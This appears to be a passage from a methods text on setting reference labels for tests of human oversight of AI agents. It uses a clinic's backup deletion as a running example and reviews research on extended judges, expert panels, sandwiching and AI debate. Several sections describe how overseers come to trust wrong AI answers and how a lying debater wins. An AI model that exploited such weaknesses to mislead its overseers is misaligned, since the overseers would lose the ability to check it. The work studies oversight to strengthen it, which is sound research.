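A kept vote is weaker evidence than a changed one, because a voter who stays may only be attached to their first choice, while a voter who switches has overcome any such attachment. Encouraging people to switch probably weakens the attachment, but measuring what remains would require a group that reads the briefing books without voting first. Someone who picked at random between the two candidates both times would also keep their vote half the time. In a four-candidate primary, a voter could prefer their original choice to the runner-up and never learn that a third candidate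 suited them better. An office manager who weighs only "delete everything" against "renew everything" could likewise miss the option of copying one folder.

Re-asking takes a lot of laboratory time, so Lau and Redlawsk also devised a measure they could compute, which they call "normative naive". It is naive because it accepts the voter's own opinions and view of which issues matter. In the laboratory, the researchers inferred which issues mattered to each voter from what that voter had looked up about two or more candidates. The measure is normative because experts judge where the candidates stand, and an issue that counts for one candidate has to count for all. The researchers then add up how well each candidate fits the voter's opinions, and count a vote for the best fit as correct.

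Lau and colleagues report that in the experiments the computed measure had a correlation of about 0.61 with re-asking, and the two agreed in over 74% of cases. If each had independently classed two-thirds of votes as correct, they would have agreed 56% of the time. So they measure something in common, but they disagree on about a quarter of voters, and the data don't show which is right. A re-asked voter may have clung to a bad choice, or the computed measure may have left out something the voter cared about but never looked up. The computed measure has the great advantage of needing only survey answers. Lau and colleagues could therefore apply it to voters whom nobody could have briefed and asked again, and they estimated that on average 75.1% chose correctly in the nine American presidential elections from 1972 to 2004.

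Using the computed measure, Redlawsk and Lau mostly found that the voters who read most did not choose best. In a two-candidate primary, a typical voter who read a moderate amount voted correctly an estimated 59% of the time. The estimate was 52% for those who read a lot and looked up the same things about each candidate, and 49% for those who read a lot but unevenly, although neither drop was statistically significant. Across the primaries, voters who read little, and unevenly, did significantly better than the moderate group. Redlawsk and Lau favour overload as the explanation, meaning that extra information confuses people once there is more than they can handle.

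A more mundane explanation is that the computed measure is easier to satisfy for someone who looks up two issues than for someone who looks up twenty. Redlawsk and Lau therefore tried a standard that counted every available item for every voter. The heavy, even-handed readers did somewhat worse on it in the primary. In the general election they now did better than the middling group, but their lead over that group was only about half that of other voters.

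These results are a warning about how to run an extended judge, because a manager who receives ten times as many documents with the same deadline may decide worse than before. They are not a reason to withhold information, since the participants were reading against the clock and chose for themselves how much to read. The arrangement of the documents may matter too. Among participants who read a lot and divided their reading evenly between candidates, those who compared candidates issue by issue were more often correct than those who studied one candidate at a time. For the clinic, that would mean a page comparing the cost, legal risk and reliability of all three options, instead of a separate file on each.

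### Three time limits

In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) measured how people's judgments change with extra time by recording each person's answer to the same question at three time limits. They wanted to train AI systems to predict slow, careful judgments from quick ones, because careful judgments are expensive to collect. In an estimation task, people judged which of two quantities was larger, for example whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, and could not look anything up. In a fact-checking task, they used a search engine to judge whether statements by American politicians and journalists were true. Participants first gave a quick answer as a probability, then had two further periods to revise it, the second longer than the first.

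| | Estimation | Fact-checking |
|---|---|---|
| Successive time periods | 15, 60 and 180 seconds | 30, 90 and 360 seconds |
| Participants | 619 | 594 |
| Questions | 2,379 | 1,769 |
| Judgments | 18,577 | 7,974 |

Slow judgments were more accurate than fast ones on average, but the differences were smaller than Evans and colleagues had hoped. People often began at 50% and became more confident in one direction or the other over time. Confident fast answers were less likely to change.

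They attribute the result to tasks that didn't require enough thought and research. They recommend tasks on which a little more work produces a slightly better answer, because people who expect no benefit from further work will avoid it unless someone pays them well. The time limits were also short. Even the longest was about eight minutes, and people could finish early, so some "slow" judgments took 30 seconds or less. Participants also revised an answer they had already given, so some of the similarity may come from attachment to that first answer. For these reasons the experiment is weak evidence about what a week with the files would do for the manager, but it does show that people who are offered more time don't necessarily use it to think more.

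Half of Evans and colleagues' participants answered five questions or fewer, and the researchers could not distinguish real differences between people from noise. In the estimation task, they couldn't rule out that the best two-thirds of participants were all equally accurate. They suggest collecting far more answers from each person, adding practice questions and removing ambiguous ones. A researcher who wants to know what a particular manager would decide, rather than managers in general, also needs many decisions from that manager, because a few may not be enough to separate the manager's own judgment from noise.

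They also point out that slow judgments need not be about matters of fact. In another task, they asked researchers how useful a machine learning paper was for their own work, which depends partly on the reader's aims. This is closer to a deference query than guessing the weight of a whale is. Too few volunteers took part to provide enough data.

### When time and materials are not enough

Re-asking assumes that a person with enough time and all the materials will reach the right answer by their own standards. The benchmark GPQA, which Rein and colleagues published in 2024, shows that this can fail badly on technical questions. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions to be "Google-proof". Highly skilled people from outside the relevant field spent over 30 minutes per question on average, with unrestricted web access. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form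 Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives their accuracy as 34%, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options. People who held or were pursuing doctorates in the field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting errors they identified in retrospect.

If those non-experts had been extended judges, about two-thirds of their labels would have been wrong. This is a severe test because the question writers set out to stump people who had a search engine, and most deference queries will be easier. GPQA Diamond, a popular subset of 198 questions, is unsuitable for measuring the gap because it contains only questions that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong, which guarantees a large gap. But the full set still shows that half an hour with nearly all the world's published knowledge may be of little use to someone who can't tell which parts matter.

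A judge given more time and materials can also go wrong by trusting the AI. For *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions each over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Participants first gave a probability for each answer. They then read an answer and argument from the AI model GPT-4 and gave a new probability. The researchers had truthfully told them that GPT-4 was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". Finally, participants searched the web for about 20 minutes, without AI, and gave a last probability. Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

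Searching did help on average, roughly doubling the odds participants gave to the correct answer between reading the AI's answer and finishing their research. But GPT-4 was right on three-quarters of the questions, so becoming more confident in the AI usually meant becoming more confident in the correct answer. Participants also became more confident in the AI on the questions it got wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that finding support for any claim in an answer made participants more confident in the whole answer. A wrong argument can contain many true statements, and a search will confirm those first. The manager could make the same mistake by checking ten folders that the agent correctly described as duplicates and concluding that the agent was right about the eleventh.

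Final accuracy was 74% for people who saw only GPT-4's answer and 73% for those who also had its research questions. Ten other people searched the web without any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to establish whether judges do better without the AI's answer, but their scores suggest that judges differ a great deal even with the same time and materials.

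In a different experiment with 192 people, Recchia and colleagues let participants question an AI model directly. Their accuracy rose to 71%, still below the model's own 75%. Half the participants first read arguments that the model had written for both possible answers. This didn't raise their accuracy overall, but these participants did better on the questions the model had got wrong. That comparison was exploratory, so it needs repeating. Still, giving an extended judge the best case for deleting the store and the best case for keeping it would take little effort.

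In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked with an AI model answered questions more accurately than either people or the model alone, and suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. But Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people sent more messages in conversations that ended in a wrong answer (5.6 on average) than in those that ended in a correct one (4.5). In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 5.8 and 3.6. On reading comprehension questions, the length of the conversation made no measurable difference.

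The reanalysis suggests that many people answered from their own knowledge when they had it and otherwise accepted what the model told them. That would be enough for the person and model together to outperform either alone, even if nobody detected an error by careful questioning. The figures show that researchers can't take a long session as a sign of a reliable label, although talking longer may not cause the mistakes, since hard questions may lead to longer conversations. In a deference query, the manager can legitimately contribute a fact that the agent lacks, such as the takeover of the old practice. But when only the agent has noticed the decisive fact, the manager has no such knowledge to rely on.

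### When to stop

Nobody has unlimited time, so researchers need a rule for deciding how long is enough. They could extend the session until decisions stop changing. For example, a judge could record a decision at the end of each day, and the researchers could stop once it has stayed the same for three days. With a group of judges, they could stop when fewer than 2% of decisions change from one day to the next. Such a rule can identify sessions that were too short. If 20 of 100 judges change their decision on the second day, one day was not enough.

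An overseer who stops once their judgment stops changing can still settle on an error. Redlawsk and Lau discuss a similar rule for voters, who might stop reading when their opinions of the candidates stop varying. They object that this rule assumes the unread information resembles what the voter has already read, which nobody can know without looking.

The clinic's store shows how badly the assumption can mislead. Suppose it has 500 folders, and the manager opens 50 a day in random order. After three days they have opened 150, so there is a 70% chance that they haven't reached the one that matters. In that case, every folder they have seen is a duplicate, and they would have approved the deletion on each of the three days. The rule would then close the case with the wrong label. Asking the manager how sure they feel would make matters worse, because every harmless folder adds to their confidence.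 Participants in the study by Recchia and colleagues would likewise have grown surer while mistaken on many of the questions that GPT-4 got wrong.

People can become more confident without becoming more accurate, even with tools designed to help them check. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that set out a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident in their decisions, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

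A better rule requires both a stable decision and a record of what the judge has examined. Before the session, the researchers list the places where a decisive fact could be, such as every folder without a duplicate, the contract and the clinic's legal correspondence, and they don't accept a stable decision until the judge has been through the list. They can also have two judges start from opposite ends of the materials and check whether the judges reach the same decision, or ask someone else to spend an hour looking for a fact that would change the judge's mind. None of this helps if the decisive fact is somewhere nobody thought to list, or if the judge reads it and doesn't understand it. In the second case, the judge has an ability gap, and more days with the same documents may only produce the same wrong answer.

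### Hours, fatigue and fading effort

*Predicting Slow Judgments*, a description by the research organisation Ought of its project with Evans, estimates that one slow judgment could take five hours of deliberation and research. In their experiment, Recchia and colleagues paid $17.50 per question, so having 106 people answer 48 questions each cost about $89,000 before bonuses. If each search lasted the suggested 20 minutes, this paid for roughly 1,700 hours of searching. At the same hourly rate, a five-hour judgment would cost about $260, and labelling 200 test cases this way would cost about $52,000 and take 1,000 hours.

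Researchers can't hire more people to speed up this labelling, as they can with most kinds, because the labels have to come from the overseer. For one office manager, 1,000 hours is about six months of full-time work. Recruiting similar people would reduce the work for each person, but it would also weaken the main reason for choosing this method.

People also put in less effort than researchers pay for. Evans and colleagues first hired workers from an online marketplace, but found it hard to design payments that encouraged full effort without cheating, so they turned to volunteers. In the later part of their experiment, Recchia and colleagues told participants they could spend more than 20 minutes per question and offered $15 for each of 45 questions answered correctly. Few used the extra time, and participants still became more confident in wrong AI answers. At least one participant handed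 the work to another person, which the rules allowed. This does limited harm in a test of factual accuracy, but a substitute's answers would be useless as a record of what a particular manager values.

Incentives can at least slow people down. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a 2025 fact-checking study, raters spent longer on each task when they could earn a bonus. Every form of AI assistance also made them take longer, and they took longest when they received search results alone, possibly because they read them carefully. Extra materials take time to use, so researchers who add documents to a case should also allow more time.

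Fatigue is a plausible danger over such long sessions, though it doesn't always appear in short ones. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges compared pairs of documents and picked the one they thought a human had written. The share who picked the comparison group's document barely changed, from 45.87% early in the session to 45.74% in the middle and 46.03% at the end. But many of these judgments took only seconds, and a manager on the fourth day of reading storage records has a much harder job. Researchers can check for fatigue by varying the order of cases and repeating a few early ones near the end.

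Researchers could save many hours by using quick judgments to select the cases that deserve slow ones. Evans and colleagues suggest spending a fixed budget on a mixture of the two, since quick judgments often agree with slow ones. Researchers should also give the full week to a random sample of the cases in which the manager is confident in the quick answer. A manager who has read a clear but misleading paragraph will be confident too, and the resulting errors are the most important ones for the test to find.

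## Asking a panel of domain experts instead

An office manager who lacks the relevant expertise could spend a week on the storage records and still misjudge them, while a records lawyer or a storage engineer might need only an hour to judge them correctly. Researchers can therefore ask a panel of specialists to set the reference judgment and compare the manager's decision with it. Medical researchers often use expert panels this way when no single test can establish whether a patient has a disease.

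The resulting label records what specialists would decide, though, while the reference is supposed to be what the manager would decide. Substituting one for the other depends on three premises:

1. The experts know the facts that matter to the case.
2. When the experts agree, they are right.
3. What the experts decide is what the overseer would decide knowing what they know.

### What the experts know

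Experts know their field, but the answer to a deference query often depends on a fact about the particular case. The records lawyer knows how long a clinic must keep patient files, but not that this clinic took over another practice. The panel's knowledge of the case depends on the file the researchers prepare, and if that file is only a list of folders, the panel lacks the fact that decides the case.

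Medical panels usually work from a summary written by someone else, who has already decided what is relevant. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 81 studies in which two or more experts set the final diagnosis from several test results. The experts read paper summaries in 79 of them, and also saw original material, such as scans, in only nine. In *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies* (Handels, Wolfs and colleagues, 2014), three experts diagnosed patients with suspected dementia from written case descriptions. Only one thought the descriptions contained enough information, and two would have liked to see the patient or a real clinical picture.

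Experts also make mistakes in their own field, as the 65% score of GPQA's specialists shows, and the term "expert" is loosely defined. Bertens and colleagues found that studies often gave little or no evidence of their panel members' expertise, such as their profession or years of experience. For the clinic, researchers could list the questions the case raises (what the law requires, whether a copied folder would stay readable, and whether a patient might still need the file) and recruit someone competent to answer each. A mixed panel can answer more kinds of questions, but voting becomes a problem because a lawyer and a doctor can outvote the only engineer on whether a disk is reliable.

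### From several opinions to one label

In the simplest procedure, each expert studies the case and votes alone, and the majority answer becomes the label. Working separately keeps a forceful member from swaying the others and lets chance errors cancel. If three experts are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). An odd number of members prevents ties between two options. With three options, a panel of three can still tie, since one expert may want to delete everything, another to renew the contract, and the third to copy the folder.

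In *adjudication*, the experts discuss a case until they agree on one label. They often label the cases independently first and discuss only those on which they differ. Alternatively, an additional expert, usually a more senior one, can decide the disputed cases. This saves a meeting, but the labels on the hardest cases then depend on one person.

Published studies vary widely in how they do this. Among the 63 studies in the review by Bertens and colleagues that reported a panel size, 29 used two experts and 18 used three, and the largest panel had nine. The reviewers consider three or fewer low, since researchers convene panels because the diagnosis is difficult. In 51 studies the experts decided in a joint meeting, and in 17 the researchers combined individual opinions. Only 29 studies reported how they handled disagreements. Of these, 13 used discussion, 10 used an additional expert, and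 the rest used further information, a vote or an average.

Of the 81 studies, 67 (83%) left out key information about the panel, the material it saw or the way it decided. Many reported a "consensus diagnosis", which might mean that the experts argued until they agreed or merely that there was a panel. Readers often can't tell whether a label records agreement, a two-to-one vote or the opinion of the most senior panel member. The review covers work up to May 2012, and reporting had not improved over the years before that.

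The choice of procedure can change many labels. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, compared voting with adjudication for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that doctors grade from photographs on a five-step scale. Three retina specialists graded 1,813 usable images separately, then discussed every image they had disagreed on. After discussion, they classed 210 images as showing moderate or worse disease. A majority vote of their earlier grades had missed 25 of these (11.9%), and each specialist alone had missed between 18% and 26%. Of the remaining 1,603 images, the majority had graded only 10 as moderate or worse.

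Compared with discussion, voting mostly failed by missing disease. Three ophthalmologists graded the same images, and their majority grade differed from the specialists' adjudicated grade on 193 of them. The most common reason, in 69 cases, was that the ophthalmologists had missed a microaneurysm, a minute bulge in a blood vessel. If only one grader spots such a bulge, the other two win the vote, but in a discussion that grader can point it out. Similarly, if only the storage engineer notices that the clinic's oddly named folder has no duplicate, a vote would approve the deletion, but a discussion would probably stop it.

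However, Krause and colleagues took the adjudicated grade as the truth. The same three specialists produced both sets of labels, and nobody checked either set against an independent test. The 11.9% therefore measures how often discussion raised a grade past the threshold, which may differ from how often it corrected a mistake. Many of the corrections are believable because anyone could recheck them in the image, for example by looking again at whether a spot was a lesion or dust on the lens. In other cases the specialists agreed on where one grade ends and the next begins, which made them more consistent but revealed nothing new in the image.

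Agreement after a discussion is weak evidence of accuracy, because the discussion is meant to produce agreement. The dementia experts in the study by Handels and colleagues answered three questions about each of 11 patients, then met with a facilitator to discuss the patients on whom they differed. Average agreement rose from 52% to 94%, but their average confidence stayed at 85%. They had also made agreement easier by letting a patient with both Alzheimer's disease and vascular damage count as either. They still failed to agree on the diagnosis of one patient. The method was at least quick, with each expert spending about six minutes on a case alone and the group about nine minutes discussing a disputed one.

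Researchers can check a panel's consistency by giving it some old cases again without the earlier labels. They should also have it discuss a sample of the cases on which everyone agreed. The retina specialists discussed only the images they disagreed on, so any lesion that all three had missed went uncorrected. Similarly, if three experts all failed to notice the clinic's folder, they would approve the deletion unanimously, and under the usual procedure they would not discuss the case.

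### Whether the panel should read the explanation

If the researchers include the agent's explanation in the panel's file, the panel can have the same incorporation bias as a re-asked manager. Suppose managers match a panel that hasn't read the agent's explanations in 70 of 100 cases. If reading them changes the panel's answer to the manager's in 10 of the other 30, the score rises to 80, although no manager has decided any better. The score rises most for the most persuasive style of explanation, even if that style misleads both the managers and the panel.

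The obvious remedy is *blinding*, which means withholding the tested item from the panel. In the review by Bertens and colleagues, 53 studies reported whether they had withheld any test results. Of these, 32 had withheld at least one, and 23 of those 32 had withheld the result of the test under evaluation. The other 21 studies gave the panel everything. One reason to do so is that a panel that can't see an informative test will make more mistakes of its own.

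In *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn's disease)*, Taylor, Mallett and colleagues (2014) describe a trial that accepted some incorporation bias for this reason. It compares two kinds of scan for finding Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the gut that often affects parts of the small bowel that a normal colonoscopy can't reach. Panels of gastroenterologists and radiologists see both scans, along with the other tests and six months of the patient's history. As a safeguard, they record whether each test result was clear or doubtful. The trial's leader and statistician then check the first 50 patients' results for suspicious patterns, such as panels letting a doubtful result from one of the two scans override clear results from other tests.

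A panel can also decide twice, first without the tested item and then with it. This is called *staged disclosure*, and the difference between the two decisions shows how much the item influenced the panel. Only two of the 81 studies in the 2013 review did this, and Taylor and colleagues judged it impractical for a trial of 334 patients because of the staff time. The two decisions are also not independent. The dementia experts diagnosed each patient from the first visit and again after seeing two years of follow-up. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated the influence of the earlier diagnosis on the later one at 5.7 on average.

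Blinding a panel to an AI agent's explanation should be easier than blinding it to a scan. A scan is itself evidence, whereas the explanation mostly describes evidence in the folders and the contract. Researchers can give the panel those and leave out the explanation. If the agent has worked out something the panel can't reproduce, such as a comparison of several million files, the researchers can check it and pass on the result as a plain table, without the agent's wording or recommendation.

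Staged disclosure is still useful on a sample of cases. When the panel changes its label after reading the paragraph, the explanation has corrected the reference if the panel can name a folder it had overlooked, but has probably just persuaded the panel if it can't point to any new fact.

Researchers should also hide from the panel what happened after the decision. In 21 of the 81 diagnostic studies, the panel saw follow-up information, which makes sense for a disease that was present all along. But a panel that knows whether anyone later asked for the clinic's records would judge the manager partly on luck.

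### Sandwiching

AI safety researchers have planned experiments in which experts provide the reference. Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed choosing a task at which an AI model is better than one group of people but worse than a group of experts, so that it is "sandwiched" between them. The less capable group tries to get good work out of the model without the experts' help, and succeeds if it reproduces the experts' judgments. For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound health advice from a language model trained on both medical research and a great deal of nonsense. The aim is to practise supervising systems that know more than their supervisors while experts can still check the results.

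A test of deference queries has much the same structure. The manager is the non-expert, the agent knows more about the backup store, and a panel then judges whether the manager decided well.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) develops the proposal in more detail. The non-experts keep improving their method until they are convinced it works, and the experts evaluate the results only after that. Keeping the experts out until the end keeps their knowledge from leaking into the results. It doesn't prevent incorporation bias, because experts who grade a fluent answer may find it convincing. They could avoid this by writing down their own answers first.

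Bowman and colleagues used no experts in their experiment. They took the existing answer keys of two multiple-choice tests as the reference, and describe this as a relaxation of the design. One test, MMLU, consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams. The other, QuALITY, asks about short stories of around 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes for a story that normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. People scored 75.4% on MMLU and 76.8% on QuALITY with the model's help, and 57.2% and 48.6% without it. The paper also lists "expert" scores of 90.0% and 93.5% from earlier publications. The MMLU figure was a guess at what a committee of specialists would achieve.

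An answer key is a good reference for an exam question because the examiners have made sure the question has one right answer that is the same for everyone. A deference query may not have such an answer, so the experiment left open whether a panel could have supplied the reference. One commenter on Cotra's essay thought medical advice was an easy subject for sandwiching because people largely agree on the standards for judging it. More recent data on doctors and psychiatrists suggest otherwise.

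### When experts disagree

HealthBench is a large test of the health advice that AI models give. Doctors read a model's reply to a conversation and decide whether it meets a written criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 doctors, covering 29,511 cases. The doctors split on 22.5% of the cases, which is better than chance, but not by a wide margin. They said "met" 77% of the time, and two doctors answering at random at that rate would have split on about 35%.

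Little of the disagreement came from some doctors being stricter than others. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 2.4% of the variation in labels to the doctor and 15.8% to the criterion, leaving 81.8% as a residual. Dropping the votes of seven unusual doctors reduced the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. Finding and removing harsh graders would therefore do little to reduce disagreement on a panel of this kind.

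The 81.8% residual includes more than disagreement between doctors. Because the analysis had no separate term for the case, it also includes ordinary differences between good and bad replies, about which the doctors may have agreed. It also mixes lasting differences of opinion with momentary lapses. No doctor judged the same case twice, so the data can't show how often doctors would have disagreed with themselves.

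The most useful finding concerns missing information. A separate group process had already tagged many of the conversations by type of uncertainty, which allowed this comparison:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Share on which doctors split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Some that better information could remove | 3,420 | 28.0% |

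Removable uncertainty, which covers missing context and ambiguous phrasing, multiplied the odds of a split among the doctors by 2.55. Missing context alone, which was tagged separately, multiplied them by 1.56. Real medical uncertainty made no measurable difference, perhaps because doctors can agree that a question is open and that a good reply should admit it.

This is encouraging, because researchers control what goes into a panel's file. The effect may matter more than Borgohain and Mariathas suggest. They play it down because the tags explain only about 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, but if better information brought the third row of the table down to the level of the first, splits across all the tagged cases would fall from about 19% to 13%. This assumes that the missing information caused the extra splits, which a comparison of tags can't prove. Either way, most of the disagreement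 would remain. Most splits also had no majority to provide a label, because 94.1% of the cases in the full dataset had only two doctors.

Some disagreements come from what experts value. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. After a 90-minute training session, the psychiatrists rated each response on eight five-point scales. Reliability, the share of variation in ratings that reflected differences between responses rather than differences between raters or noise, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, where anything below 0.40 counts as poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the range only to 0.223–0.556.

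The psychiatrists disagreed more about some of the most dangerous situations. Their ratings deviated by an average of 0.598 points on responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.566 on those that risked supporting self-harm, compared with 0.461 on responses about attention deficit disorder. The average was slightly higher, and the highest of all, for responses that might reinforce hallucinations, at 0.602. All of these deviations are around half a point on a five-point scale, and reliability also falls when the rated items resemble one another, so the low coefficients don't mean that the psychiatrists gave very different ratings.

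The psychiatrists applied different standards on one scale, which measured how clearly a response set out the limits of an AI system. One gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, and reserved high marks for responses that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. This more lenient psychiatrist gave 170 responses a 4, and the stricter one gave 163 of those a 2. Averaging their scores for those 163 responses gives a 3, which neither psychiatrist thought was right.

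Jafari and colleagues give three reasons against having the psychiatrists adjudicate their disagreements. The psychiatrists had already trained together, and further discussion might have produced conformity instead of better judgment. Their differences came from coherent clinical philosophies, so someone would have had to abandon theirs to reach agreement. Adjudication also assumes that there is a correct answer to find, but one psychiatrist remarked that "There's no blood test for a good response."

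This reply is strong for the scale about limits and weaker for the others. The researchers held a training session before the ratings but didn't try adjudication, and training can't replace discussion of a particular response that one person thinks dangerous and another doesn't. Discussion might have revealed that somebody had missed a sentence, as the retina specialists had missed lesions. Even in the dispute about limits, the psychiatrists could have settled in seconds whether the response says that it comes from an AI, leaving only the question of whether it has to say so.

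The retina specialists had a similar dispute, because some had used a wider zone than others when deciding whether fatty deposits near the centre of the retina called for a referral. They resolved it in discussion by returning to the standard protocol, but the psychiatrists had no agreed rule to return to. For a deference query, a panel can settle any question it could answer from the files, such as whether the folder has a duplicate. If its members still differ because one is more cautious, talking them into agreement would hide a choice that belongs to the overseer.

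### When experts agree and are wrong

A unanimous panel can still be wrong. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, reports an extreme example from web design. In an A/B test, a company randomly shows visitors one of two versions of a page and counts which version gets more of them to buy or sign up. Fifteen practitioners, each with at least two years' experience running such tests, looked at screenshots from 50 past tests and picked the version they thought had won each one. The original page had won 25 of the tests and the new version the other 25.

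The practitioners were right 48.5% of the time, no better than tossing a coin. The majority vote of all 15 was right on 24 of the 50 tests. Even their confident answers were right only 49.3% of the time. Yet they agreed well beyond chance, with an average kappa of 0.53 between pairs, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. They seem to have shared beliefs about what makes a page work, but those beliefs didn't predict what visitors did.

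The study comes from a company describing its own product for predicting A/B test results, so the company had an interest in showing that people predict them badly. Dooskin labels the result exploratory, and 50 tests is a small sample. But the result is consistent with an earlier survey that the paper cites, in which more than 200 practitioners guessed the results of eight tests and averaged 2.3 correct, about what chance would give.

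Statisticians have a simple formula for how much a panel loses when its members make the same mistakes. Suppose each expert's error has variance σ². The average of *n* unrelated errors has variance σ²/*n*, so it shrinks as the panel grows. If every pair of experts has errors with correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n

Setting this equal to the variance for a panel of unrelated experts gives the number of independent experts that the real panel is worth:

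effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Dooskin estimates ρ at 0.54. The 15 practitioners therefore count as 15 ÷ (1 + 14 × 0.54) = 15 ÷ 8.56, or about 1.8 independent ones. Adding more people of the same kind would hardly help:

| Panel size | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 15 | 15 | 6.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 1.8 |

The effective number of experts can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.85 here, no matter how large the panel is. Three lawyers who learned about medical records from the same few lawsuits may provide little more information than one, so the next person added to the clinic's panel should be someone who learned the subject another way.

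The formula can mislead, because experts can also vote alike when they all know the answer. If 15 lawyers correctly apply the same clear rule to every case, their votes have a correlation of 1, so by the formula they are worth one lawyer. One would have been enough, but that is no reason to distrust the label. The correlation between the experts' errors is what matters, and researchers can measure it only on cases where they know the right answer from another source. The A/B tests were such cases. The practitioners did no better than chance on an evenly balanced set, so knowledge of the winners can't explain why they agreed.

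Web practitioners also had a harder task than most panels will. They lacked the decisive facts, because a screenshot doesn't show how thousands of visitors will behave. A panel that can open the clinic's folder and read the law has a much better chance of being right. Panels are more likely to be wrong about predictions, such as whether a former patient will ever ask for an old file. Specialists may share a rule of thumb that none of them has checked, and their agreement could then be mistaken for knowledge.

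### Whose decision the panel makes

Even if the panel gets every fact right, its decision is the manager's only if the manager would weigh those facts in the same way. Another commenter on Cotra's essay gives the example of a business owner and a lawyer who draw up a contract together. The owner knows roughly what they want, but only the lawyer knows the law. The commenter points out that the right standard is the contract a business owner who was also an expert in contract law would write. A panel of lawyers wouldn't meet that standard because, like the single lawyer, it wouldn't know what the owner wants.

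The three psychiatrists read the same responses with the same instructions but had different priorities. In interviews afterwards, one said that avoiding harm came first, another looked for replies that would lead someone to seek help, and the third gave most weight to the user's cultural background. If an overseer had to approve one of these responses, the panel's label could at most indicate what they would decide if they shared the majority's priorities.

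The choice of panel members therefore partly determines the answer. If two of three psychiatrists put safety first, a majority vote will usually follow their view, and replacing one of them could reverse the result even though the facts are the same. Jafari and colleagues make the same point about averaging, which they describe as a policy choice that people mistake for a neutral calculation. A researcher who adds a second records lawyer to the clinic's panel because one was available may bias every label towards keeping the files.

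Researchers can test whether overseers would make the same decision as a panel if they knew the same facts. They would ask the panel to list the facts it relied on, give that list to a group of office managers without revealing the panel's decision, and ask the managers to decide. If 48 of 50 managers refuse the deletion, as the panel did, the panel's decision is a good substitute for almost any informed manager's. If only 27 refuse, the panel's decision mostly reflects its own priorities. This test works only if the managers can understand the facts once the experts have stated them.

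The panel's label should pass this test in the original clinic case, but would probably fail it in the version that depends on the manager's promise to the retiring doctor. In that version, adding specialists or giving them longer to discuss the case would not bring the label closer to that manager's decision.

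## Tasks whose hidden facts the experimenters control

An extended judge and an expert panel both have to discover the facts of a case, and both can overlook a folder that would change the decision. In a hidden-fact task, the experimenters plant that folder themselves, so they can write down the label before any manager sees the case. A manager then reads an explanation and decides without opening the mock store. If the manager approves the deletion, the experimenters know that the decision was wrong and which fact the manager lacked.

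The experimenters can also be confident that no other fact would change the answer. They wrote every letter at the mock clinic, so they can state exactly what full information consists of. At a real clinic, someone might still find an unopened letter that forbids the deletion.

### From hidden pixels to hidden stories

The design comes from research on how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) studied *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. Because there were few such capable systems to experiment on in 2018, the paper proposed giving the AI systems information that the judge can't see, so that their extra knowledge stands in for better reasoning.

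Their experiment was a game about handwritten digits. Two AI debaters see the whole image, while the judge, an image classifier, sees none of it at first. One debater names the correct digit and the other names a wrong one. They then take turns revealing single pixels until the judge has six. They can choose misleading pixels but can't fake them. The judge then picks whichever of the two digits fits those pixels better.

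The judge, a classifier, recognised 59.4% of the digits from six pixels chosen at random. When the debaters chose the pixels and the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. This fell to 74.4% when the liar did not have to commit and won whenever the judge guessed wrong. Irving and colleagues also built a version for people that used a photograph of a cat or a dog, but they played it only informally.

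The liar's successes show how the rules of a hidden-fact task can distort its results. Most successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Debaters could reveal only pixels that contained ink, so an honest debater couldn't point to a blank spot where an 8 would have had a stroke. The decisive fact at the clinic is also that something doesn't exist, in this case a duplicate of the folder. If experimenters let the agent support its explanation only with quotations from files, it couldn't show that there is no duplicate, and managers would make mistakes that a better explanation couldn't prevent.

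Later experiments replaced the image with a long story and the pixels with short quotations. Many of them used the same reading test, QuALITY.

### How QuALITY gets its labels

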